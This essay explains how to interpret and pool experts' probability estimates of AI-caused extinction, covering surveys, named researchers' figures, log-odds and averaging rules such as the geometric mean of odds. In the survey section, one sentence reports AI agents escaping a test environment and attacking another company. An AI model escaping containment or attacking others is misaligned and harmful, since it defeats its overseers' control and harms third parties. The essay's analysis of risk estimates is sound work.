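# How to weigh the most alarmed and the most dismissive experts on AI risk

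## The spread of expert opinion on AI risk

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity or permanently strip people of control over their future. A few consider this close to certain if companies keep developing AI as they do now. Others consider it barely worth discussing. Many of the rest give it a modest probability, often around one in ten. The dispute is decades old, but it drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of gambling with people's lives.

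The main worry is loss of control. Companies now give work to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. An agent can do damage while pursuing a goal that somebody set in good faith. If such systems outperformed people in most fields, people might be unable to stop them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that such a system could design viruses, carry out cyberattacks or cause chaos just by talking, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Sceptics doubt that such powerful systems are near, that they would pursue harmful aims, or that people would fail to correct them in time.

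A person with no expertise cannot check most of these claims, and the people who can check them disagree. The commentator Richard Hanania writes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there is none on this question.

### Credences, odds and p(doom)

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The best-known credence in discussions of AI is p(doom), a half-joking name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The exact event and date vary by speaker, so two people's figures may not be comparable. Here, "alarmed" refers to people at the high end of the range and "dismissive" to people at the low end, and neither word is a judgement on their reasons.

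Percentage points understate disagreement near 0% and 100%. Someone who answers 1% and someone who answers 0.01% differ by less than one percentage point, but the second person thinks the event is a hundred times less likely. Log-odds show this gap better. If p is the probability, the odds are p divided by (1 − p), so 1% is 1 to 99 and 0.01% is 1 to 9,999. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 0 for 50%, about −4.6 for 1%, and about −9.2 for 0.01%. On this scale, the two low answers are about as far apart as 1% and 50%. These distances correspond to strength of evidence, since evidence strong enough to move a person from 0.01% to 1% would also move a person from 1% to about 50%.

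It also matters how a person arrived at a number. An independent impression is what someone would believe from the arguments alone. An all-things-considered view is what they believe after also counting other people's opinions as evidence. Getting from the first to the second usually involves some deference, which means adopting or moving towards another person's view because of who holds it rather than because one has checked the reasons. Hinton gave an unusually clear example in 2024. His own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but he said he doesn't normally give that figure because other people think the risk is lower. He said a figure that took account of everyone he knows would be 10 to 20%. Most people who publish a p(doom) don't say which of the two they mean.

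### What researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Its fourth round went out in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, describes the method. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people who should not have been invited.

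The respondents estimated the probability that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces this wording from the 2023 round. Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The median answer in December 2024 was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, up from 16.2%.

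Neither average shows how widely the answers vary. Hanania reports that the researchers' answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%. So a quarter of the sample thinks the danger is 1% or less and another quarter thinks it is 25% or more. The odds at those two boundaries differ by a factor of 33. People often report this result as "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance", which is misleading because 10% is only the median and the field has no common view.

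Nine in ten of the people contacted did not answer. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team found its addresses. The answers were about 21 months old at publication and predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The survey team cautions that nobody knows how accurate expert opinion is on an unprecedented event.

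Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a different complaint about the 2023 round, objecting to how the question was framed. The article also links the concern with extinction to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most beneficial use of resources, and relays the charge that speculation about the far future draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination. The worry about framing has some merit. Portfolio notes that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. But the two findings do not conflict, because a person can think extinction is 10% likely and still spend most working days worrying about something else. In the AI Impacts survey itself, far more respondents were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly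 set goals (46%).

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The 169 participants were either experts in fields relevant to existential risk or superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate forecasters in past tournaments. They estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biology and AI, answered dozens of shorter-run questions, exchanged their reasons, and could earn money by persuading one another. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

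AI divided the groups most. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and about 3% among AI specialists. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* wrongly cites the specialists' figure as the result of the whole tournament. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and financial incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that the gap comes partly from a general sense of how fragile the world is and only partly from what participants knew about AI. The expert group was unusual in that about 42% of its members had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament closed shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI figures are best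 read as a record of opinion at that time.

Estimates of AI risk can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the talks began. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the 5% median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey largely to the audience's self-selection, along with changes in wording and the passage of two years.

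### Named voices along the range

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is at the top of the range, with a p(doom) of 99.9% according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give no percentage, but their claim is the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superhuman AI made with current methods.

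Several people from inside the leading companies have given estimates that would have seemed eccentric a few years ago. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said about 50% and gave no date. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gives more than 10% within the next decade. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher Paul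 Christiano, who gives no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which could mean 2% or 40%.

The best-known dismissive expert is Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Andrew Ng, another prominent machine-learning researcher, takes a similar view. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long argued that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nobody has a method for producing a probability of extinction from AI that is worth acting on, so they do not belong anywhere on the range of estimates, even at "about 0%".

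The table puts some of these figures on a common scale.

| Whose figure | Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | 1 to 262 | −5.6 |
| Lower quartile of AI researchers, December 2024 | 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| Median AI specialist in the 2022 tournament | 3% | 1 to 32 | −3.5 |
| Median AI researcher, December 2024 | 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| Upper quartile of AI researchers, December 2024 | 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |
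| Irving | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

In percentage points Irving stands about midway between the superforecasters and Yampolskiy. In log-odds he is closer to the superforecasters.

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts in a mature technical field do not disagree this much about how a machine will behave. They suggest that nearly every Manhattan Project scientist would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be a catastrophe. Wide disagreement about AI would then show that its makers do not understand what they are making, which is bad news if they keep making it more powerful. This seems right as an argument against complacency, and they concede that it does not establish their thesis. But if the field is too immature for anyone to be confident that AI is safe,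 it is hard to see how it could support their near-certainty that AI built by present methods kills everyone, and that conclusion has to rest on other arguments.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

The figures in the table are answers to several different questions, which explains some of the differences between them.

The event being estimated varies most. IDM describes a study by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. Its estimates sound more alarmed than Hubinger, but someone could accept every one of them and consistently put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand.

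Dates can change when forecasts are retold. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which runs to 2036. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the body, but its opening summary says "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. The AI Impacts question has no deadline in its main form. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that it randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions, one of which covers only the next hundred years, and that all three had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction varied more, from 38% to 51% depending on the wording.

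Assumptions about regulation are harder to see because most people don't state them. Suppose two experts both think the risk is 40% if governments do nothing and 2% if they regulate well, but one puts the probability of good regulation at 90% and the other at 10%. The first has a p(doom) of about 6% and the second about 36%, though they disagree only about politics. A reader commenting on Hanania's article points out that if some low forecasts already assume governments will step in, nobody can cite them as evidence that governments don't need to. Williams, by contrast, stated his condition, so it would be wrong to quote his 70% as an unconditional forecast.

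Even the answer format can affect estimates. In a survey of the general public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") produced estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader asked whether the percentage scale might explain the experts' high figures. A staff member replied that the effect was probably weaker for experts, most of whom already had settled views, and for superforecasters, who are used to handling probabilities. That is plausible, but even a weaker effect could still be enormous. Another participant suspected that the examples shown with the question mattered more than the odds format itself.

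Question wording affects AI researchers' answers on topics close to AI risk. In the December 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would perform every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Small differences between p(doom) figures, such as 5% and 10%, therefore deserve very little weight.

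Hinton's published estimates show several of these effects together. The If Anyone Builds It website cites his independent assessment of more than 50%. QUT's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports his estimate as 10 to 20% for extinction within three decades. TechSpot gives the same range for AI systems that "take over", which need not mean that everyone dies, and quotes him calling this "just a wild guess". In September 2026 he agreed on the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate.

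Hinton's figures measure different things, so they don't show that he has changed his mind a great deal or calmed down. The figure above 50% is his independent impression, and the 10 to 20% is what remains after he defers to others. The newest figure covers only ten years. If the risk were spread evenly over time, 10 to 20% in thirty years would be roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade, so his latest statement is, if anything, more alarmed. At a steady 10% per decade, the total risk would pass 50% in about 66 years. Nobody, including Hinton, claims that the risk is that even, but the arithmetic shows that a person could hold his highest and lowest figures at the same time.

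Still, clearer wording does not remove the disagreement. The tournament's superforecasters and AI specialists answered the same question with the same deadline, and their medians differed by a factor of eight. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey faced nearly identical wording, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Unstated expectations about regulation may explain some of these differences, but those expectations would have to vary a great deal to explain all of them.

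### Three senses of "extreme"

People on both sides call their opponents extreme, which can mean at least three things. A view may be far from what other experts think, it may assign a probability so close to 0 or 1 that it leaves almost no room for error, or it may come with a radical policy demand. Because these often occur together, it is easy to overlook that a view can be extreme in one sense but not the others.

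Irving's 50% is far from the other experts' estimates, since at least three quarters of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave a lower figure. But 50% is also the most uncertain credence possible, as it is equally far from 0 and 1. A superforecaster who said 0.4% in 2022 gave a figure very close to 0, but one that was ordinary within the group, and a quarter of AI researchers still answer 1% or less.

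A person can support radical policy without holding an unusual estimate of the risk. Someone with the median view of 10% might reasonably demand that all work on more powerful systems stop because, according to IDM, many risk-management frameworks treat even a 10% chance of a much smaller catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Others with similar estimates draw a milder conclusion. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Nanda, who puts the risk at 10% or more, stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work there lowers it. Researchers in the AI Impacts survey were also divided over which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the present one. A low p(doom) does not by itself commit anyone to the dismissive side's radical policy of building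 ever more powerful systems as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky comes closest to being extreme in all three ways. In 2023 he wrote in *Time* that data centres in countries that break limits on computing power should face destruction by air strike. But the claim he makes with Soares is conditional on superhuman AI being built. A person could accept it in full and still have a p(doom) of 15% because they expect governments to prevent that. An objection to one kind of extremity also doesn't carry over to the others. Being appalled by the air strikes is not a reason to lower a probability, and an estimate of 99.9% could be overconfident even if it would be unsafe to continue developing AI.

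## Averaging rules and the weight they give to extremes

Estimates of AI risk range from well below 1% to 99.9%. One way to summarize them is what statisticians call pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule, such as taking the average. The choice of rule matters because the common rules give very different answers when the estimates are far apart. In the latest AI Impacts survey, for instance, the mean was nearly twice the median.

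### Four rules and one panel

Suppose five experts give a p(doom) of 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 95%.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, or (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n. For this panel it is about 22.2%. Four of the five experts put the risk at less than half of that.

The median is the middle value in a sorted list of estimates, or the mean of the two middle values if the list has an even number of them. Here it is 5%.

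A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest estimates and averages the remaining n − 2k. With k = 1, the panel's trimmed mean is (1% + 5% + 10%) / 3, or about 5.3%. A Winsorized mean keeps every expert on the panel but replaces each estimate that trimming would drop with the nearest one it would keep. The estimates become 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 10%, and their mean is 5.4%.

The geometric mean of odds takes more work. It converts each probability into odds, multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

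O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then O / (1 + O). Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same result and is easier to follow. The five log-odds are about −9.21, −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 and +2.94. Their average is −3.20, which means odds of about 1 to 25 and a probability of 3.9%. The experts at 5% and 95% are equally far from 50% on this scale, so together they have the same effect as two people who answered 50%.

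### Moving one voice at a time

The rules differ most in how they respond when somebody who is already extreme becomes more so.

| Rule | Original panel | 95% becomes 99.99% | 0.01% becomes 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.2% | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% |

When the alarmed expert goes from 95% to 99.99%, the arithmetic mean rises by only about one percentage point, because the increase of five points is divided by five experts. But the expert's odds rise from 19 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, a factor of 526, so the geometric mean of odds is multiplied by the fifth root of 526, or about 3.5. If the alarmed expert stays at 95% and the dismissive expert goes from one in ten thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean falls by two thousandths of a percentage point, but the geometric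 mean of odds falls by more than half.

The arithmetic mean of a panel like this one depends mostly on the high estimates. The expert at 95% contributes 19 of the 22.2 percentage points, and without that expert the mean would be 4%. Removing the dismissive expert would raise the mean to 27.8%, but how dismissive that expert is makes almost no difference, since even an answer of exactly zero would leave the mean at 22.2%. High estimates have this much influence because most of the panel is near 0. On a panel where most people answered 99%, a lone low estimate would have the same influence.

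The geometric mean of odds depends most on the estimates nearest to 0 or 1. An answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled figure zero whatever the others think, and an answer of 100% makes it certainty. This is a serious weakness when the estimates are guesses. Hardly anyone can tell by introspection whether they believe something at one in ten thousand or one in a million, and someone who wants to move the result only has to add zeros or nines to their estimate. If one of the five experts shifted by six orders of magnitude, as the public did when the answer format changed, the pooled odds would rise or fall by a factor of about 16.

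The median doesn't depend on how extreme any answer is. The alarmed expert could lower their answer from 95% to 11% and the median would still be 5%. This protects the median against exaggeration, but it also discards whatever that expert knows, except that their answer is above 5%. The median can also be fragile when a panel splits into two camps, because it is then just the larger camp's answer. If six people answer 0.1% and five answer 50%, the median is 0.1%, and it jumps to 50% as soon as one person changes sides.

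### Where the middle lies

The rules produce different results even for two people who want to meet halfway, so the disagreement doesn't depend on an unusual panel or a reckless outlier.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together two camps to argue about AI, and their typical estimates were 0.12% and 20%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates, about 10%, is the midpoint on the scale of probabilities, while the geometric mean of odds, about 1.7%, is the midpoint on the scale of log-odds.

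A compromise at 10% moves each side by about ten percentage points, but it demands much stronger evidence from one side than the other. The person at 0.12% has to multiply their odds by about 93, while the person at 20% has to divide theirs by a little over two. A compromise at 1.7% changes each side's odds by a factor of about 14, but the alarmed person moves more than 18 percentage points and the dismissive person less than two. Either could reasonably object to the other's choice of midpoint.

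The midpoint between two estimates also depends on the scale used to average them. If two people put the annual chance of some catastrophe at 10% and 0.1%, the mean of the probabilities is about 5% a year, which implies an expected wait of about 20 years. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1% a year, or a wait of roughly a century. Averaging their expected waits of 10 and 1,000 years gives 505 years. All three calculations are correct, but arithmetic alone can't determine which quantity should be averaged.

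### What the theory of opinion pools recommends

Statisticians and philosophers have tried to choose between the rules by asking what requirements a good one should meet. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the early work. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews the main theorems, which show which rules meet a few given requirements.

Suppose a group's probability for an event must depend only on its members' probabilities for that event, and that if all the members hold the same opinions, the group must hold them too. When there are more than two possible states of the world, the only rules that meet both requirements are weighted arithmetic means, known as linear pooling. The weights can differ between people but must stay the same for every event, so the rule can't give a biologist more weight on pandemics and a programmer more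 weight on AI. Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure for representing a group, but not as a way of getting at the truth.

The case for the geometric mean of odds rests on a requirement called external Bayesianity, which is that when everyone receives the same new evidence, updating first and then pooling should give the same result as pooling first and then updating. Suppose the five experts see evidence that is twice as probable if AI leads to catastrophe as if it does not. This likelihood ratio of 2 doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean of odds rises from 3.9% to 7.5% in either order. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on the order. If the experts update first, their mean is 25.4%, but updating the original mean of 22.2% gives 36.3%.

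Critics of the geometric mean have a good reply to this argument. The new evidence was more probable on the alarmed expert's view than on the dismissive expert's, so the alarmed expert has earned more weight. Anyone who adjusts the weights accordingly and then takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the updated estimates gets 36.3%, the same as averaging first and then updating. The inconsistency came from treating the experts as equally credible after one of them had made a better prediction.

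Whether the experts share their evidence matters more than the choice between the two means. Dietrich and List argue that external Bayesianity makes sense when experts have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. If each has separate evidence, agreement should make the group more confident than its members. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who all assign 90% to an event, each because private information raised a much lower starting estimate. The pooled figure should then be above 90%, which no average can produce. For such cases, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and correcting for the background information that everyone shares.

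That correction can greatly change the pooled estimate. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online critique of the geometric mean, gives an example with two experts who each find independent evidence and arrive at 25%. If they both started from 50%, the combined evidence should take them down to 10%. If they both started from 10%, it should take them up to 50%. For the five-expert panel, the same calculation gives a pooled risk of about one in nine million with a shared starting point of 50%, and above 90% with a starting point of 1%. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers and watched the same systems, so nobody should treat their estimates as five independent pieces of evidence. But the example shows that we can learn little from a list of probabilities without knowing where the experts started.

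*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a survey, judges the rules by practical as well as epistemic goals. It also considers imprecise probabilities, where pooling produces a range instead of one number. For a panel whose estimates run from 0.01% to 95%, the range would accurately reflect the disagreement but add little to what the reader already knew.

### Trimming the ends

Jose and Winkler (2008), in *Simple robust averages of forecasts*, note that a plain mean often beats more complicated rules but is sensitive to extreme values. In their data sets, trimmed and Winsorized means were slightly more accurate than the plain mean and carried less risk of a large error. They suggest trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or Winsorizing 15–45%, and doing more of it when the forecasts vary more. Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, examined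 the nine forecasting methods behind the best combination in the M4 competition, a contest in predicting time series. After they dropped the inaccurate and redundant methods, a trimmed mean of the others did almost as well as the full combination.

These gains are modest, and the M4 forecasts came from statistical methods applied to time series. An outlier among such methods is often just a faulty model. An outlier among AI experts may also be wrong, but may be the only one who has noticed something. Trimming discards the most extreme views without examining whether they deserve attention, which is the question the reader wanted help with.

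A trimmed mean also discounts the alarmed camp more than the dismissive one. On the five-expert panel, it removes one alarmed and one dismissive expert, and the mean falls from 22.2% to 5.3%. Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the alarmed expert, because the dismissive one barely affected the mean. A trimmed mean can still be a sensible choice, but nobody should describe it as discounting both camps equally.

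### Pushing the average away from 50%

Another adjustment goes in the opposite direction and makes the pooled forecast more extreme. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by a. If a is above 1, the forecast moves away from 50%. With a = 2.5, a pooled 60% becomes 73% and a pooled 10% becomes 0.4%. The name for this is extremising.

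Their first reason is that the probability scale has ends. If the best available estimate is 90%, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low. Random errors therefore pull the arithmetic mean towards 50%. Likewise, if the true risk from AI is small, random errors alone would make the mean of many estimates too high. The median avoids this problem as long as errors in either direction are equally common.

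The second reason applies to the median too. Forecasters sensibly give less extreme probabilities because they know they are missing information. If many people say 60% and each relies on different facts, someone who knew all of those facts could be much more confident than 60%. Extremising is meant to recover that confidence. It doesn't imply that any of the forecasters made a mistake, and each may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 60% happen 60% of the time.

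Baron and colleagues tested the method in a tournament on world events. In its first year, 1,973 forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and questions stayed open for 56 days on average. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. On 80 questions with two possible outcomes, the best value of a was 1.78 for the median of the self-described experts and 3.08 for the mean of the non-experts. Extremising improved the non-experts' score from 0.196 to 0.139. The experts needed less extremising, presumably because they were missing less information.

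*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used a related method that works with log-odds and has a single adjustable parameter. The method did better than several widely used rules on predictions by more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events.

On the five-expert panel, extremising by a factor of 1.78 would turn the median of 5% into about 0.5%. This assumes that people hold back towards 50%, which is natural for a question like "Will the government win the vote?". It is much less natural for human extinction, about which a cautious person who knew nothing might say 1% or less. If the experts held back towards 1%, correcting for this would mean pushing the pooled figure away from 1%, and the same factor would turn 5% into 16%. Some versions of extremising do push away from a historical baseline instead of 50%, but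 human extinction has no track record from which to take one, so both the direction and the size of the correction are uncertain.

### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

The researcher Jaime Sevilla argued in September 2021 that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online discussion of the same problem, notes that the rule is externally Bayesian, a theoretical advantage, and that work by Satopää and colleagues supports it empirically. Another reason to use it is that the arithmetic mean wastes information. If an outsider says 10% and a well-informed insider says 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the insider says 0.01%, it is still about 5%, even though the insider now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

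The example is persuasive partly because the reader knows who the insider is. Otherwise, the reader would have no reason to assume that the lower number comes from the better-informed person. *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with 20 coin flips. One expert gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. Another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's number is less extreme, but the claim is far more remarkable. Whether 95% or 0.01% is the more remarkable claim about AI likewise depends on what one should have expected before hearing any arguments, and the two camps disagree about that too.

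The critique also describes a simple case in which the arithmetic mean is correct. Suppose that one expert has taken account of everything and the others add nothing, but there is no way to tell which expert it is. Each then has an equal chance of being the right one to follow, so the right estimate is the mean of their probabilities. For the five-expert panel, this means giving the 95% estimate a one-in-five chance of being correct. Anyone who accepts that chance should accept a mean of about 22%, so a reader who finds 22% absurd presumably thinks the most alarmed expert is less likely than that to be right.

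A more technical objection to geometric pooling is that its result can depend on how finely the question is divided. Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One thinks it is 9% extinction and 1% permanent disempowerment, and the other thinks the reverse. Pooling their overall estimates gives 10%. Pooling the three outcomes separately gives 3% for extinction, 3% for disempowerment and 90% for neither. These add up to only 96%, and rescaling them to 100% makes the chance of catastrophe 6.25%, lower than either expert believes. The arithmetic mean gives 10% both ways. Defenders reply that rescaling is a normal repair and that such cases are somewhat contrived. For AI risk they are not contrived, since surveys differ in whether they ask about extinction alone or include disempowerment.

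Two examples from the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why arguments of this kind don't settle the matter. In the first, nine people say that the chance of winning a lottery is one in a hundred million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket well worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million. In the second, ten people give similar numbers for the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine of them work out how unlikely a random match would be, but the tenth looks the sequence up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The high estimate is the best informed in this case, yet the geometric mean gives it little weight. Alarmed experts on AI risk think they are like the person who looked up the sequence, while dismissive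 experts think the alarmed are like the person who said one in ten for the lottery.

Results from real forecasts slightly favour the geometric mean of odds. A user of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, compared the rules on 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Without weighting, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the arithmetic mean 0.138. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than changing the rule. Extremising the geometric mean by a factor of 2.5 made it slightly worse, but a factor of 1.5, tried later on recent questions, improved it.

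Part of the geometric mean's advantage may be that it extremises forecasts, since it usually lies further from 50% than the arithmetic mean does. It will therefore tend to do better when forecasters are underconfident, as Metaculus users were before 2020, but it could do worse when they are overconfident.

### From short-run questions to a single event

All of these tests used questions that resolved fairly quickly, and there are several reasons to doubt that their results apply to human extinction.

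The tests provide little evidence about how to treat very small probabilities. Metaculus forecasts in that comparison ran from 1% to 99%, so they can't show how to treat somebody who answers 0.01%. Among 10,000 events that each had a 0.01% chance of happening, we would expect only one to happen. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very small forecasts. When an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and almost zero for a forecast of 0.01%, a difference too small to notice over a few hundred questions. A rule can therefore do very well on such a test and still mishandle the part of the scale where AI experts disagree most.

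The experts may also disagree for different reasons than the forecasters did. People who predict an election can each see a different poll or news report, and pooling their forecasts combines that information. But much of the disagreement about AI is over how to judge arguments that both sides know well. Baron and colleagues note that if forecasters know they already have all the available information, a should be 1, which means no extremising. Their method also assumes that errors are equally likely on both sides of the best estimate. If a whole field is too complacent or too frightened, the result of every rule here will be biased in the same direction.

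Short-run questions often ask whether something newsworthy will happen soon, and usually it doesn't. A rule that pushes low forecasts still lower therefore usually scores slightly better. That helps when predicting the next two months, but it gives little reason to lower an estimate for a new kind of technology over several decades.

It is also hard to choose a trimming percentage or extremising factor, because researchers found the best values by looking at outcomes they already knew, and those values vary with the people and the questions. Baron and colleagues later found data in which the best extremising factor, a, was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. With a = 0.5, the five-expert panel's median of 5% would become about 19%. Finding out whether experts on AI catastrophe need a factor of 0.5 or 2.5 would require a long list of similar catastrophes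 that they had tried to predict.

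## When splitting the difference is justified

Suppose one expert puts the risk from AI at 20% and another at 0.12%, typical estimates from the two camps the Forecasting Research Institute convened. Splitting the difference seems fair to both, but it requires a reason to expect the best estimate to lie between theirs. That question is more basic than which scale to use to find the middle.

The argument for splitting the difference has four premises: the experts are equally reliable on the question, they have comparable evidence, their errors are independent (so each opinion is a check on the other), and nothing apart from the dispute itself favours either of them. Leaning towards one expert would be arbitrary if all four premises are true. If any is false, the midpoint might still be a good estimate, but it needs some other justification.

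### Equally reliable people who disagree

According to the equal weight view, someone who disagrees with an equally reliable person should give both opinions the same weight. Elga (2007) defends this view in *Reflection and Disagreement* with the example of a horse race. Two friends watch a close finish, and each regards the other as an equally good judge. One becomes confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure that she was right, she would have some evidence that she is the better judge. After many such disagreements, she could be almost certain of it without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd, because comparing two sets of opinions can't show which set is more accurate.

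*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) describes two diners with equally good records at mental arithmetic who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks they should now consider the two answers about equally likely. Neither has gained any reason to think the answer is $44.

A diner who wants to stay confident needs a reason that doesn't rely on the disputed calculation. The diner can't argue that the share is $43, so the friend must have slipped. But if the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could reasonably ignore that answer, because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it.

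Elga reaches the same verdict through a more exact version of the view. Your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right in a disagreement of this kind. If you know that your friend makes 80% of the mistakes when the two of you disagree in hot weather, then when you disagree on a hot day you should be 80% confident that the mistake is your friend's. The view therefore also covers advisers who are more or less reliable than you, and Elga says that it is not in general a rule for averaging probabilities. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) examines several obvious formulas for the view and finds them untenable.

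### Objections to equal weight

The philosopher Thomas Kelly is the best-known critic of the equal weight view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he describes two people who have the same evidence for a hypothesis. One is 70% confident in it, the other is slightly less confident, and each accepts that the other's figure is perfectly reasonable. The equal weight view requires both to change their figures, but Kelly sees no reason why they should. A defender can reply that the case is impossible because any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence. Kelly calls this the uniqueness thesis and notes that it is a strong claim.

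Christensen replies, without relying on the thesis, that even if the evidence permits a range of credences, two people who are far apart have reason to suspect that at least one of them is outside that range. This seems right for answers of 0.12% and 20%. Anyone who thinks both are reasonable responses to the same evidence must think the evidence about AI permits almost anything, in which case neither camp could accuse the other of misreading it.

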